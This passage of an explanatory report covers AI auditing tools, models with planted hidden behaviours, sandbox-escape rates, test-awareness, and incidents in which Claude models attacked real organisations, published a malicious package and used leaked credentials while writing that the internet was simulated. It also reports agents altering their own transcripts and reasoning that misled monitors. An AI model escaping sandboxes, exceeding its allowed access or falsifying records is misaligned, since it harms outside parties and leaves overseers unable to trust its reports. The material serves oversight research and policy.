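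Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later gave the same kind of model to automated auditors, which are also language models. Auditors with the activity-to-text tool found the cause of the misbehaviour more often than those without it, and they could find it without the training data. This matters for outside auditors, who rarely see that data. They would still need access to the model's internal activity, which the police in the earlier example wouldn't have.

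*AuditBench* (2026) reports less favourable results for internal tools. It consists of 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, which it denies when asked. Internal tools sometimes helped the automated auditor, but it did best with a tool that had other language models write many varied prompts. Some tools that worked well alone didn't help once the auditor had to decide when to use them and how to interpret the results.

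Models that had learned their behaviour from documents were also easier to audit than models that had learned it from demonstrations. Marks and colleagues' model learned about its scorers from documents, so the tools' success on it may overstate how well they would work on other models. A trait that nobody planted might be even harder to detect, since the auditors wouldn't know whether there was anything to find.

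### What a system card can support

When a laboratory releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a long report on the tests it ran beforehand. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the contents of the November 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.2. The card's chapter on alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developers intend, has separate sections on behaviour during pilot use, automated behavioural tests and "white-box" evidence from inside the network.

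The behavioural tests produced the clearest numbers. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, and the model could solve most of them only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the share of scenarios in which each model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox:

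| Model | Scenarios with an escape |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

That is a large improvement under test conditions, but a model that behaves well only when it detects a test would get the same 3.1%. Mythos 5.2 said more often than any other recent Claude model that it suspected it was in a test, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

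Internal tools offer a partial way round this. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) discusses an experiment on an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaved in 0% of certain tests. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal activity associated with awareness of being tested, the figure rose to roughly 8%. The suppression may also have disturbed the model in other ways, so 8% isn't necessarily its rate in real use, but the increase is still good evidence that the original 0% was too reassuring.

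Anthropic weighs the different kinds of evidence and judges the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations to be low. Readers can check a rate like 3.1% against the description of the test, but no formula turns the rates into "low". Two months earlier, in the *System Card* for Mythos 5.1 (2026), Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from very low to low, citing greater uncertainty after a series of incidents during cybersecurity tests.

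### What Claude wrote and what Claude did

In these tests, Claude had to break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompts stated that Claude had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the connection open, and Claude attacked real organisations. Anthropic reported three such incidents in July 2026 after reviewing 141,006 test runs.

That review had missed a set of runs, so it didn't find a fourth incident, which came to light in August, even though the logs were intact. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first stage flagged. The second search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

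At first, Anthropic treated the incidents mainly as operational failures because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic told Congress that the incidents were not evidence of misaligned goals, then later retreated from that statement. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concluded that the models had behaved recklessly and interpreted evidence in a biased way. Anthropic also conceded that it should not have made strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had written.

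The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5. It published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site from which most Python software comes. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and Mythos 5 used credentials that leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. Anthropic's conclusions about this case rest on different kinds of evidence:

| Conclusion about Mythos 5 | Evidence | Kind |
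|---|---|---|
| It attacked real systems | The record of its actions | Transcript |
| It described the internet as simulated and explained away signs that it was real | Its written reasoning | Transcript |
| It could recognise those signs | Separate copies, shown each piece of evidence alone, judged 79% of it to come from real systems; in the incident, Mythos 5 did so about 1% of the time | Behavioural test |
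| Doubts about the simulation didn't stop it | Adding signs of a real system made it write that the target might be real in 88% of replays instead of 11%, but it went ahead in about 45% either way | Behavioural test |
| Its stated certainty may not have matched its internal state | In 44 of 234 actions where it called the environment simulated, the activity-to-text tool indicated that it was real | Internal evidence |

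For the replays, researchers edited what the model saw, as others had edited X-rays, and reran it from that point. When they inserted a line explicitly stating that the host was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by the original route, but in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

Reminders worked for only a short time. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when a message restating the limits of the task was the last thing in its input, but in only 40% when the message came three turns earlier. A single transcript could not have shown these rates. Anthropic suspects that the model's own recent activity pushes it to continue, and that this momentum also affected how it interpreted evidence.

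Anthropic also replayed another incident, in which an internal research model broke into outside systems, recognised the name of a real company and stopped. In replays from that point, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. The original outcome may therefore have been luck, although the transcript makes it look like a safeguard that worked. Anthropic notes, however, that a model with a small chance of stopping at each step might still stop eventually.

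The internal evidence is the weakest of the three kinds. The 44 actions amount to 19%, but interpreting that figure would require knowing how often the tool indicates a real environment when the model is in a genuine simulation. A second tool compares internal activity with the activity that typically precedes a given word. It found signs of words such as "probably" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, against a baseline of 8.2% in matched sentences. Anthropic says these results only weakly suggest a mismatch and are inconclusive by themselves.

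The activity-to-text tool also produced phrases such as "building a justification for continuing" for 4% of the answers in which Mythos 5 denied doing harm. Anthropic notes that this may be harmless, since the model was writing an argument for continuing and the tool may have just described the text. Results for the research model are a little stronger. The tool found signs of rationalisation in 10 of 210 answers where the model carried on, and no reliable sign in answers where it acknowledged that the targets were real and stopped.

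Anthropic says it trusts written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. A transcript is the best record of what happened, but the replays seem more convincing as evidence of why, because the written reasoning had already misled Anthropic once. It also misled new monitors that Anthropic tested, which read a model's reasoning after the fact. They missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action, caught such behaviour reliably.

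Investigators of the OpenAI breach had less evidence. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts. The agents had looked for ways to falsify their own transcripts, and METR found successful small alterations in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. According to Henry, neither METR's report nor OpenAI's mentions any analysis of the model's internals. METR couldn't question the main model, which OpenAI said was no longer available to its own researchers. Without the model, nobody could run the kind of replay that showed how rarely Anthropic's research model backed off.

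### Monitors and leads

In December 2026, Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, wrote that the team's priorities had shifted over the previous year, partly because of investigations like these. The team used to aim mainly for a complete account of how a network works, which has proved difficult. It now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months, including monitors that inspect a model's internal activity for misbehaviour that the model doesn't put into words. Anthropic already runs monitors based on activity-to-text tools, but Lindsey says they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

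In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team had reported a similar turn, away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards problems where they can measure progress. They also acknowledged that most existing techniques work poorly on large models that act over many steps, the kind of behaviour both sets of investigators had to explain.

A monitor can be useful without being right every time. If it flags 50 conversations and 10 contain a real problem, the engineers have found 10 problems by reading 50 conversations. But a customer who wants to know why a model refused her loan needs the explanation to be right in her one case. Banks are nevertheless interested. Cesa and Cardona Castellanos (2026), in *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability*, interviewed two Barclays analysts about their method for monitoring AI through its internal workings.

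### What developers have to report

The main reporting rules for the most capable models are the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) and California's SB 53, a law that took effect in January 2026. Developers sign the European code voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act.

| | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk" | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; the fullest duties apply above $500 million in annual revenue |
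| Report on a new model | Goes to the EU's AI Office | Published on the developer's website |
| Main contents | How the model should behave, test results, safeguards, outside evaluations and the reasons for considering the risk acceptable | Intended uses and restrictions; large developers add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators |
| Serious incidents | First report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

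The European code also covers less powerful general-purpose models. Their developers document details such as each model's design, training data and computing needs, and share some of this with companies that build on the model. The company that adapted a language model for the police could therefore learn something about the model's origins.

For models with systemic risk, the code requires at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Random selection keeps developers from picking only flattering examples. Five samples are enough to show what a test looks like, but far too few to check a rate such as 3.1%.

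Neither set of rules requires a developer to trace an answer through the network or to show that written reasoning is faithful. Developers can submit such evidence, and regulators would have to judge how much weight to give it.

The two sets of rules may treat an incident like the one with Mythos 5 differently. The European code counts cyberattacks involving a model as serious incidents and requires a first report within five days. SB 53 defines a critical safety incident more narrowly. Most of its categories involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and Anthropic mentions none of these in its account.

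Another category in SB 53 covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. It excludes tests designed to provoke deception. When Anthropic later ran a monitor on the transcript, Mythos 5's reasoning misled it, but Anthropic found no attempt at concealment and no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading. If the law requires something like intent, a regulator would have to rely largely on internal evidence that Anthropic calls inconclusive.
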